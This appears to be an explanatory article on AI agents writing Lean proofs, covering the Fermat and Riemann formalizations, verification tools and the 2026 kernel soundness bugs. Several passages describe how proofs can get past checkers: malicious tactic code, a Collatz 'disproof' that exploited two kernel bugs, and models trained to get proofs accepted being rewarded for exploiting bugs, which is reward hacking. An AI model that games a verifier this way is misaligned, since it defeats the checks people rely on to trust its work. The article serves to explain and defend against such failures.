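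The tests also catch many bad plans. Random testing disproved at least one proposed lemma in 32% to 46% of runs, depending on the benchmark. Lean rejected 45% to 59% of the proposed splits because the lemmas didn't yield the goal.

Their trained model of 8 billion parameters proved 62.0% of 427 tasks from three benchmarks, with up to 32 runs per task. The best other prover reached 23.8% with 128 attempts. The more useful comparison keeps the model the same. On Verina, a set of 189 introductory programming tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b proved 20.1% when it wrote whole proofs and 44.9% when it split the goals first.

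Li and colleagues note that they didn't match the computing budgets. Their system also revises each lemma's proof up to 128 times using Lean's error messages, while whole-proof baselines mostly sample independent scripts. ProofCoder solved a third to a half fewer lemmas when it couldn't build on earlier attempts, so revision alone could account for much of the gain from 20.1% to 44.9%.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* uses a stronger baseline, in which the model corrects its proofs directly. On a pilot set of Lean programming tasks, this direct repair solved 46.2%, and a system that splits goals recursively solved 69.2% with the same model. These percentages match 6 and 9 tasks out of 13, or the same fractions of a multiple of 13, so the set may have been very small. The recursive system also has a proof reviser and a component that stops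 unpromising attempts, which may explain part of the difference.

These results favour decomposition for code somewhat more than the comparisons on mathematical proofs did, but no experiment compares the two methods with the same tools, feedback and budget.

Newer models have also made the older benchmarks much easier. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built EasyProver, which runs on Claude Fable 5 and lets an agent delegate lemmas to other agents. It settled all 189 Verina tasks and 597 of 600 verification conditions (nine by disproof) in NTP4VC, a benchmark drawn from industrial software. Specialized provers had proved at most 3% of NTP4VC with eight attempts.

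Ganguly and colleagues then made a harder test by translating Rust programs into Lean, including their overflow checks, array bounds and loops. EasyProver proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements about these programs, with a limit of 30 minutes per statement. They didn't run Fable 5 without delegation, so we can't tell from these scores whether delegation helped.

The design reduces how much each agent has to read. An agent may need dozens of tool calls to prove a lemma, but its parent agent receives only the result. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents in one run, which is far more work than would fit in one conversation.

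### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n > 2. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents proved it in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. Anthropic says the agents wrote about six billion tokens.

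The overall plan came from a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. A counterexample to the theorem would give an unusual elliptic curve, the Frey curve. The proof shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function, and then derives from it a modular form of a kind that doesn't exist. The agents had to fill in the steps between this plan and what Mathlib already contained, including proofs of several deep theorems that it lacked.

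The early attempts failed because the agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). The run succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that stores the plan outside the agents as a graph of stated theorems.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a shared file full of `sorry` doesn't work at this scale. Agents that edit the same files interfere with each other, and a change to one file can force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it. Earlier projects sent all changes through a single merge queue, which became the bottleneck.

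Prove2Me separates statements from proofs. Each theorem has a fixed statement that nobody can edit after publication. A proof is a separate file, and it may import other theorems on the platform even if they are still open. Chen and colleagues call a proof that uses open theorems a proof-sketch. For the parity theorem, with its two intermediate equations posted as theorems, it would look roughly like this:

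```lean
import Theorems.Thm_parity_h1
import Theorems.Thm_parity_h2

theorem solution (n : ℕ) : ∃ m, n * (n + 1) = 2 * m := by
  induction n with
  | zero => exact ⟨0, rfl⟩
  | succ k ih =>
    obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ih
    exact ⟨m + k + 1, (parity_h1 k).trans (parity_h2 k m hm)⟩
```

This file contains no `sorry`. The gaps are in the theorems it imports, which different agents can prove at the same time. Each agent needs only the statements of the theorems it uses, much as a programmer can call a function without reading its code. Once every theorem that a result depends on has a proof, the platform marks the result as proved. In the Fermat run, the final theorem and two of the deepest results it depends on were marked as proved within the same minute.

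A mistake in a fixed statement can waste a lot of work, since other agents may already be building on it. Other agents therefore usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, but these reviews weren't reliable. On the last day, after another agent had objected to a lemma, an agent found that it had approved the lemma even though it was false. It had wrongly cancelled r in r·F = r·G to get F = G, where F and G are maps into an elliptic curve or a similar object. This cancellation can fail, just as 10° and 190° are different angles but give the same direction when doubled.

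The plan also changed during the run. On day 7 the agents restructured the dependency graph, which temporarily reduced the number of proved theorems in it. Their time estimates were often far too high. On the morning of day 5, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, one of the main ingredients, but the agents finished it that evening.

Prove2Me checks each proof against only the statements it imports, so, for example, two theorems that cite each other could both pass even though neither has a real proof. The team therefore also had to check the graph as a whole. After the run, they recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single Lean project.

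Splitting the proof let the agents work in parallel, but working in isolation also made the result difficult to maintain. According to a written assessment by Claude that Anthropic quotes, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 26% of the proof files changed, and 19% needed individual repair.

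The failed attempts already used several agents, so the change was mainly in how the agents recorded and shared the plan. The run is good evidence that a large project needs a record outside the models. It is weaker evidence about how finely to split the proofs, because it wasn't a controlled test of decomposition.

### The Stacks Project

The Stacks Project is an open reference work on algebra and geometry that Johan de Jong started in 2005. In November 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a Lean version of it that its agents had written. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta puts the original at about 7,654 pages and the Lean version at about 16 million lines, or roughly 2,100 lines per page.

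The source supplied much of the graph, since it already states its results and builds each on earlier ones. But a library has no single theorem at the top, so its definitions matter more. If two agents define the same object differently, results about one version don't apply to the other until someone proves the two equivalent. Axiom's team gave the agents only a partial hierarchy, and the agents looked for tasks they could do in parallel.

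### When is splitting necessary?

In the Fermat run, one agent wrote a 7,300-line proof of a single theorem in one file, about as long as h1's longest file, and the platform accepted it on the first try. Decomposition is therefore optional for proofs of several thousand lines, at least with strong models, but unavoidable at 13 or 16 million lines.

Most individual software proofs are far below that limit. ProofCoder's averaged between 11 and 30 tactics, depending on the model and the benchmark, and Goedel-Code-Prover's averaged 154 lines. A prover can write a script for these directly or split the goal, whichever works better. A whole codebase can produce thousands of obligations, but the verification tool does much of the splitting. The remaining work is finding the right invariants and specifications and keeping them consistent across the project. The recursive system that did well on small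 programming tasks had weak results on a benchmark built from a complete Rust cryptography library.

Even in a very large proof, the choice between a script and a sketch still arises for each theorem in the graph. The average theorem in the Fermat proof takes about 440 lines, which one agent can easily handle in a single file. Yet the proof files contain about 533,000 local lemmas, or 18 per theorem. Many of these are copies, but the agents still split their proofs much more finely than the proofs' length required.

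## What does it mean that the kernel accepted a proof?

Lean's kernel checks proof objects by the same rules whether agents write one long script or split the work into thousands of theorems, as they did for Fermat's Last Theorem. Its acceptance therefore means the same thing in both cases, and it means less than "the theorem is true".

If the kernel is correct and accepts a proof of a formal statement, the statement follows from the axioms that the proof uses, directly or through other theorems. Every term in the statement has the meaning given by the definitions that the statement depends on. To conclude that the statement is true, a reader also has to accept those axioms and Lean's logic.

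This guarantee doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof. Freer and Subramanian prove that "p and q" implies "q and p" in three different styles, and Lean turns all three into the same proof object. Longer proofs of the same theorem usually produce different objects, but the guarantee is the same whichever one the kernel accepts.

Definitions that appear only inside the proof don't matter either. If a library defines smooth curves incorrectly, its lemmas about them don't mean what their names suggest, but a final theorem that doesn't mention smooth curves still follows.

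### Sketches with open holes

Lean translates every `sorry` into a use of an axiom called `sorryAx`, which proves any statement, so Lean's acceptance of a sketch does not by itself establish the theorem. But the sketch uses this axiom only at its holes, so the rest of it establishes that the statements left unproved at the holes together imply the theorem. Each of these statements has to include the assumptions available at its hole.

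An author can make this explicit by turning the holes into hypotheses. For the parity theorem, the result looks like this:

```lean
theorem parity_from_holes
    (O1 : ∀ k : ℕ, (k + 1) * (k + 1 + 1) = k * (k + 1) + 2 * (k + 1))
    (O2 : ∀ k m : ℕ, k * (k + 1) = 2 * m →
      k * (k + 1) + 2 * (k + 1) = 2 * (m + k + 1))
    (n : ℕ) : ∃ m, n * (n + 1) = 2 * m := by
  induction n with
  | zero => exact ⟨0, rfl⟩
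  | succ k ih =>
    obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ih
    exact ⟨m + k + 1, (O1 k).trans (O2 k m hm)⟩
```

This text contains no `sorry`, and the kernel checks exactly the implication. A typed sketch gives the same kind of conditional result, as long as its expansion rules are valid.

### What to check in Lean

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a series of checks, each stricter than the one before:

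| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Lean's editor shows a double check mark, or the project builds without errors or warnings | The theorem's own proof has no open goals and no `sorry`, and the kernel has accepted it |
| `#print axioms` lists only the standard axioms | No theorem that the proof relies on contains a `sorry` or uses an extra axiom |
| lean4checker replays the compiled files through the kernel | No code slipped a theorem past the kernel |
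| Comparator compares the result with a trusted statement | The theorem is the one requested, even if the author tried to cheat |

The axiom check is necessary because the double check mark appears even if an earlier lemma contains a `sorry`. The command goes through everything the theorem depends on and reports `sorryAx` if it occurs anywhere. A complete proof in ordinary mathematics may use these three axioms:

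- **`propext`** makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. "n is even" and "n + 2 is even" are then interchangeable inside any larger statement.
- **`Quot.sound`** concerns objects that mathematicians build by treating different things as the same. One way to construct the integers is to let a pair of natural numbers (a, b) stand for a − b. The pairs (3, 1) and (5, 3) should then be the same integer, and this axiom makes them equal.
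- **`Classical.choice`** produces an element of any type that has at least one, without specifying which. It allows proofs that something exists without an example of it.

Any other name in the list needs an explanation. For example, an author could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and derive a hundred theorems about primes from it. All of them would compile, but their proofs would depend on the hypothesis being true.

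Names containing `_native` mean that the proof relies on compiled code. The tactic `decide` proves a statement by running a procedure that works out whether it is true. Normally the kernel runs this procedure itself. With the option `+native`, Lean runs it as compiled machine code, which is much faster, and adds the answer as an axiom. The reader then also has to trust Lean's compiler and every place where a library swaps a definition for a faster program, because if the two ever disagree, someone can use the difference to prove a false statement. Independent checkers can't confirm the answer because they don't have Lean's compiler.

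A project can build successfully without compiling the file that contains the main theorem, so it also helps to check that the build includes the proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists this check separately.

Finally, someone has to compare the formal theorem with the claim it supposedly supports. According to Kevin Buzzard in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI's October 2026 collection has 290 papers with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but anyone who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean had checked its main theorem.

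### Why a successful build is weaker than a separate check

Compiling a Lean file also runs it, because tactics are programs and authors can write their own. An honest mistake in a tactic does no harm, but code written to cheat can add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. It can also change the notation so that a familiar formula stands for something easier to prove, or alter other files on the computer, including those a later check will use.

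A separate check avoids much of this by running in a fresh process after the author's code has finished. In July 2026, for example, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that malicious code could use to get any statement accepted, but only while running in the same process as the kernel, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

The Lean reference puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones and recommends comparator for both. This precaution is sensible even if no model intends to deceive anyone, because developers train provers to get proofs accepted, and that training can also reward tricks that get accepted without a proof.

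### Comparator and SafeVerify

Comparator takes two Lean files. The challenge contains the theorem with `sorry` as its proof, and someone trustworthy has to write it. The solution contains the same theorem with a real proof, and may come from anyone. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page on Lean's package index, describes what happens next:

1. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can do to the rest of the computer.
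2. It exports both results to a plain format that contains no runnable code.
3. It compares the two versions of the theorem, including every definition that the statement uses, however indirectly.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through other kernels.

Suppose the challenge is the parity theorem and a solution proves, under the same name, that some m satisfies n(n+1) = m. That statement is trivial, and the kernel would accept the proof, but comparator would reject the solution at step 3. Comparator would also reject at that step a solution that kept the formula but changed the definition of multiplication.

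This protection depends on the challenge staying intact. A user who has already compiled the solution outside the sandbox cannot rely on the result, because the solution's code may have rewritten the challenge.

Some challenges also leave a definition open, and a person has to look at the answer. For instance, a challenge might ask for a proposition P, intended to be either "true" or "false", and a proof that P is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A solution can define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself, and comparator accepts the resulting one-line proof.

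SafeVerify, the tool that h1 uses to check its final proofs, works in a similar way on compiled files. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool replays the target file and the submission through the kernel and looks up each of the target's theorems and definitions in the submission. The name, kind and type have to match. The body of a definition also has to match, unless it depends on a `sorry` that the submission was supposed to fill. This exception can be too broad, because it also lets the submission rewrite a finished function g if g calls an unfinished function f.

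SafeVerify doesn't replay imported files by default, and it reads Lean's compiled files directly. Comparator's developers avoid reading compiled files this way because Lean loads them straight into memory, where someone could use a specially crafted file to attack the checker. SafeVerify therefore defends well against the shortcuts a model is likely to take, but less well against a determined attacker.

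### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. The proof is very long, but a reader who wants to know what it proves can start with one short definition from Mathlib, called `RiemannHypothesis`. It makes a claim about every complex number s that meets three conditions:

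- The zeta function is zero at s.
- s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, where the function has well-known zeros. Mathlib writes these numbers as −2(n + 1) for a natural number n. In Lean the natural numbers start at 0, so the first excluded number is indeed −2.
- s is not 1. The zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean needs one everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value at 1. This condition keeps that value from affecting the claim.

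The claim is that the real part of s is 1/2. Here 1/2 is the ordinary fraction, because the real part of s is a real number. For natural numbers, Lean would round 1/2 down to 0.

The reader also has to know that `riemannZeta` is the right function. This is easier to check from two theorems in Mathlib than from the definition. One shows that the function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and the other shows that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard result in complex analysis, only one function has both properties. The statement is also older than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already reported on this part of Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody adjusted the statement to suit Claude's argument.

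Nobody needs to read the 17 million lines to know that the theorem holds. Readers can skip even the definitions that Alpöge's library introduces, because Mathlib's statement of the theorem doesn't use them.

The checking fell to programs. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded these results on the day of the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
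| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| List the axioms of the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | Accepted |
| Run the exported proof through nanoda, a kernel written in Rust | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| Run the exported proof through con-leche, a kernel written in Lean | Accepted after 3 minutes on 64 threads |
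| Compare the five theorems with a trusted challenge, using con-leche | All five match |
| Run every module through lean4lean, another kernel | Accepted, after raising a step limit for five long calculations |

The other four theorems include the corresponding claim for a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. People often call this claim the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but that name can also refer to much broader conjectures, so anyone who wants to cite the theorem has to read its statement too.

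An older version of con-leche could not check the proof, and so neither accepted nor rejected it, because it didn't support one kind of definition that the proof uses. The newer version checked the proof.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model had helped write the proof, so it matters that other people repeated them. Dozens reported that the library compiled correctly and produced the same exported file, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their joint statement of 21 November expresses "full confidence" in the proof. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the nonprofit that develops Lean, endorsed the statement. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* attributes the verdict to the FRO, but the two communities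 issued it.

The statement confirms that comparator also found the theorem identical to Mathlib's, and it lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. A day later, ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reported that two runs with that kernel had still not finished. The discrepancy hardly affects the result, because the official kernel had already accepted every module separately and two other kernels had accepted the whole export.

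The length of a proof is a poor guide to how much a person has to read. Axiom Math, the company behind the Lean version of the Stacks Project, also announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones, most of which Mathlib doesn't yet define. Buzzard estimated that a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure the theorem was stated correctly, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib's contributors had already done this work.

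### What acceptance doesn't provide

A reader can now be certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by ENTER.CO, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted to publishing the proof before mastering the surrounding mathematics and put the output of the work with AI at over 250,000 pages.

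The announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, outlines the main idea. Mathematicians have long had a proof of a similar theorem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's version of that proof counts zeros with multiplicity, which is closely related to taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the new proof imitates multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has since published a draft explanation, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

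Benjamin Friedman argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a theorem because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority. Friedman does believe such theorems, but wouldn't claim to know that they are true without studying the proofs. Understanding a theorem does require studying its proof, but Lean's verification is better evidence than an appeal to authority, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. Sutherland's page gives the commands and the requirements, roughly 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space. Someone who runs the commands still has to trust software, but doesn't have to take another person's word for the result.

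Institutions may also require more than a successful check. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, unwire.hk reports.

If a paper accompanies the Lean code, the argument in the paper may not be the one the kernel accepted. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. But mathematicians who study the paper to understand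 the solution can't rely on Lean to have checked the steps they are reading.

The kernel's acceptance of a proof also doesn't show that the theorem was worth proving. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician who has edited a journal, points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 + 18 = 35.

### Do sketches leave more readable proofs?

A reader can follow the intermediate claims in a finished sketch and skip their proofs, because the claims stay in the text and the kernel has checked them all. The parity sketch, for example, includes the equations that the original script leaves out.

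Freer and Subramanian consider tactic proofs the fastest to write, but find that declarative ones can be easier to read later. In one example, they prove that a function that goes through a list of "allow" and "deny" decisions returns "deny" whenever the list contains one. Their tactic proof ends with a single line that handles both kinds of decision. The declarative proof treats them separately and writes out the equations for "allow", so the reader can see where the induction hypothesis is used.

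However, neither version makes it obvious that this function returns "deny" for every list. It skips each "allow" and returns "deny" when it reaches the end. The theorem is true and both proofs are correct, but a reader has to look at the function's definition to judge how useful the proofs are.

The preference for declarative proofs, like the similar views of Wiedijk and Paulson, is the judgement of experienced users rather than a measurement. Declarative proofs also have less of an advantage on a screen than on paper, because Lean's editor displays the goal after each tactic and tools such as Wiedijk's can add the missing claims to a finished script.

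A model also doesn't necessarily choose claims that help a reader. GPT-5's sketch of Euclid's proof stated the same trivial fact twice. Alpöge's library splits its proof into modules that average about 97 lines, short enough to read in one sitting, but this didn't make the proof understandable. The Fermat proof is easier to understand mainly because its agents followed a plan that mathematicians had published in 1995. A number theorist can look up the major steps there, whatever the style of the Lean code.

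## How have proof checkers failed, and what guards against it?

An accepted proof's guarantee depends on the kernel being correct, and kernels have had bugs. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several in Lean within about a month.

### Why one false theorem is enough

A soundness bug lets a proof assistant accept a proof of a false statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large algebra collaboration that used Lean, describes the worst case, in which someone uses the bug to get the kernel to certify `False`, Lean's name for a proposition that has no proof.

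With one such proof, you can prove any statement. Suppose a kernel accepts 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by n gives 0 = n for every n, so all numbers are equal and every equation between numbers holds, including 2 + 2 = 5. More generally, let A be a statement that the kernel accepts along with its negation, and let Q be any statement. Since A holds, "A or Q" holds. Since the negation of A also holds, Q must hold.

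A soundness bug affects only proofs that exploit it, whether by accident or on purpose, and doesn't make existing theorems false. `#print axioms` doesn't reveal proofs that exploit a kernel bug, because they need no extra axiom.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, concerns a step that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. The conjecture is that repeating this step leads to 1 from any starting number. Starting from 6, for example, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

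On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, the independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean in 2013, wrote a postmortem explaining what had gone wrong, and skybrian quotes from it at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

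Lean's bug was in the code for nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type defined by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. An inductive type is nested if its definition wraps the new type in an existing one, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a definition by generating an auxiliary type. If a parameter didn't appear in any of the type's fields, the kernel dropped it from the auxiliary type and so never checked it.

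Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that processes source text checks the same parameters. To trigger it, someone had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura therefore classifies it as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

nanoda did check those parameters, but it had an unrelated bug. When a proof took one component out of a structured value, nanoda didn't verify the name of the type that the component belonged to. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and nanoda already had a fix, but the old version still had the fault. The part of the Collatz proof that Lean's kernel never inspected was one that the old nanoda accepted.

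On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, and Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements. The release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), published the same day, warn that the bug could also get a false proof past comparator. They advise anyone who checks proofs from untrusted authors to update both Lean and nanoda.

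Oddly, one proof exploited two unrelated bugs that came to light within about a week of each other. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggests that models had just become good enough to find bugs of this kind. Events over the next few weeks fit Breitner's explanation well.

### The other bugs of 2026

Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers fixed the kernel bug that can be exploited only by code running in the same process as the kernel. Patrick Hulin found this bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference.

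Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0, dated 10 August 2026, list both of these fixes and three more soundness problems. One was in the module system, which controls which parts of a file other files can see. In the second, a name chosen by the author could clash with a name that the kernel generates for nested types. The third and most serious concerned universe levels, which Lean uses to rank types, with propositions at the bottom. The kernel failed to recognize that some levels could turn out to be the bottom one. Of the three, only this bug could affect users of comparator, and they could protect themselves by also running a checker such as nanoda.

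Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove `False`, all found with OpenAI's internal models. Lean's developers fixed them in a patch release on 21 August, and Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) describe them together:

- **Equality cache.** The kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal by computation. Its test sometimes fails to recognize equal expressions. The kernel stored its results in groups, so after confirming a = b and b = c it would also accept a = c, which it might have rejected without the earlier questions. Its answers therefore depended on the order of the questions. An OpenAI agent turned this inconsistency into two different false proofs.
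- **Proposition test.** Lean's kernel treats proofs differently from data, so it has to know whether a given term is a proposition. When it couldn't work this out, it answered "no" instead of rejecting the term.
- **Reference counter.** Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for running Lean programs, counts how many places use each object so that it knows when to free the memory. This counter could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, someone could use the overflow to corrupt the kernel's data and get a false proof accepted.

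In total, the developers fixed eight soundness problems between 22 July and 21 August. AI models helped to find at least five of them.

The software around a kernel can also cause false results. Lean uses GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large integers, and older versions of GMP have bugs that can produce wrong answers in rare cases. According to the release notes for Lean 4.33.1 (2026), the portable Linux releases had been using one of these versions.

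In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a very short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean's editor marked as correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the fault to a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a string. The company found it while testing GPT-5.6 on code review. The fault was outside the kernel, but it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

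Lean is not the only system under this kind of pressure. In 2026, a researcher working with Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel.

### The record before 2026

Proof assistants have had soundness bugs since they were first built. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, John Harrison recalls at least one announcement that a theorem prover had solved an open problem, when the "solution" actually came from a bug in the prover. He still considers mainstream checkers far more reliable than proofs by hand.

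Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, responded to the Collatz case in the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?*. He stresses that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems, and that a terrible new one could turn up at any time.

Yet these bugs had rarely done damage. Schmalz (2012) asked whether any prover offered stronger guarantees than Isabelle, and whether the difference mattered in practice. Paulson replied that he knew of no work spoilt by soundness bugs, but that unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties had spoilt many pieces of work.

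Paulson's observation is about people who wanted correct results. Someone trying to prove a true theorem has no reason to send the kernel a malformed data type, and would probably be suspicious if the kernel accepted it. But training a model to get proofs accepted rewards it as much for exploiting a soundness bug as for finding a valid proof. Paulson's experience is therefore only weak evidence about how often such bugs will matter in future.

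### Independent kernels

The most practical defence is to run the proof through a second kernel that somebody else wrote. The Lean developers' notes and de Moura's postmortem make it possible to see how well this would have worked in four of the cases from 2026:

| Bug in Lean | nanoda (Rust) | lean4lean (Lean) |
|---|---|---|
| Nested types (Collatz) | Old version accepted the false proof through a different bug | Has the same bug |
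| Equality cache | Rejects both false proofs | Not reported |
| Proposition test | Accepted the false proof | Probably not affected |
| Reference counter | Not affected | Not reported |

Neither of these kernels is a complete safeguard alone, but an up-to-date nanoda together with lean4lean would probably have stopped all four.

The table also shows how different kernels can share a bug. lean4lean has the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types is a translation of the official kernel's code. Writing a kernel in another language helps less if the programmer copies the original's logic. Kernels can also share a runtime. The reference counter bug didn't affect nanoda because nanoda doesn't run on Lean's runtime, whereas a kernel written in Lean normally does.

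Hindustan Times argues that cross-checking works because a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good argument about accidental errors, because if a proof written in good faith triggers a bug in one kernel, another will almost certainly reject it. But an attacker can exploit a different bug in each kernel, as the Collatz proof did, and the developers warn in their notes that others could do the same. A second kernel still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to find two bugs and exploit both in one proof.

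Checking a proof with more kernels makes it even harder for a false proof to pass. Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs checkers on a shared set of tests, listed more than a dozen entries in late November 2026, though several were variants of the same program. Most were written in Rust, one in Lean and one in x86-64 assembly.

AI agents can write kernels too, but the quality of kernels matters more than their number. Claude Code wrote one entirely in Vow, a new programming language designed for AI agents. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes this kernel as sound by construction in what it accepts. Of the 97 tests that a checker should reject, the kernel rejected 84, declined to judge 11 and got two wrong.

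### Checking an exported proof

Checking an exported proof in a separate process, as comparator does, defends well against tricks that depend on running code beside the kernel, such as the one Hulin found. It should also stop the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, since the faulty string function isn't part of the kernel.

Rechecking an exported proof with the same kernel doesn't help if that kernel wrongly accepts the proof itself, because the exported file contains the same false proof. Of the five soundness problems in the notes for version 4.33.0, three required code or files that a separate check ignores. The other two survived the export, so users also needed a second kernel to catch them.

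### Verified kernels

A kernel is a program, so people can also prove it correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a Lean kernel written in Lean, with a machine-checked proof that parts of it are correct. Early on, this work uncovered a soundness bug. But lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, so the proof can't have covered that part of the program.

The verification of two newer kernels, con-leche and con-ron, goes further. The Lean and Mathlib communities, quoted by Mint, said both have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. Both were among the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

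Candle is the most thoroughly verified system of this kind. It is a version of HOL Light written in CakeML, a dialect of ML with a verified compiler. Its correctness proof extends from a mathematical definition of what the logic's statements mean down to the machine code. A fault like Lean's reference counter bug would therefore have made the proof fail. Kumar, who published the Collatz "disproof", is one of Candle's developers. But Candle can't check Lean proofs, because HOL Light uses a different, much simpler logic.

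Verifying a kernel still requires trusting the specification and the program that checked the correctness proof. The proof shows that the kernel follows the specification, but the specification might be wrong. If Lean checked the proof, a soundness bug in Lean could in principle have let a faulty proof through, though only if the proof triggered the bug by accident or someone exploited it.

Verifying a kernel also has a mathematical limit. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A proof that a kernel never accepts `False` therefore has to assume more than the kernel's own logic does. The proof for Candle, for instance, assumes a form of set theory. This limit matters little in practice, because verification is good at finding programming errors, and the bugs of 2026 were programming errors rather than contradictions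 in the logic.

### Smaller kernels

Paulson asks in his title why Lean puts so much in the kernel. HOL Light's kernel has about 500 lines of code, compared with roughly 8,000 for Lean's. One reason for the difference is that HOL Light and Isabelle keep inductive types out of the kernel. When a user defines a type of trees, a program outside the kernel constructs it from simpler objects and proves the expected facts about it, such as the induction rule. The kernel checks these proofs like any other, so a bug in that program can't produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel contains the code for inductive types, so when that code failed to check a parameter, nothing else in the kernel caught the error.

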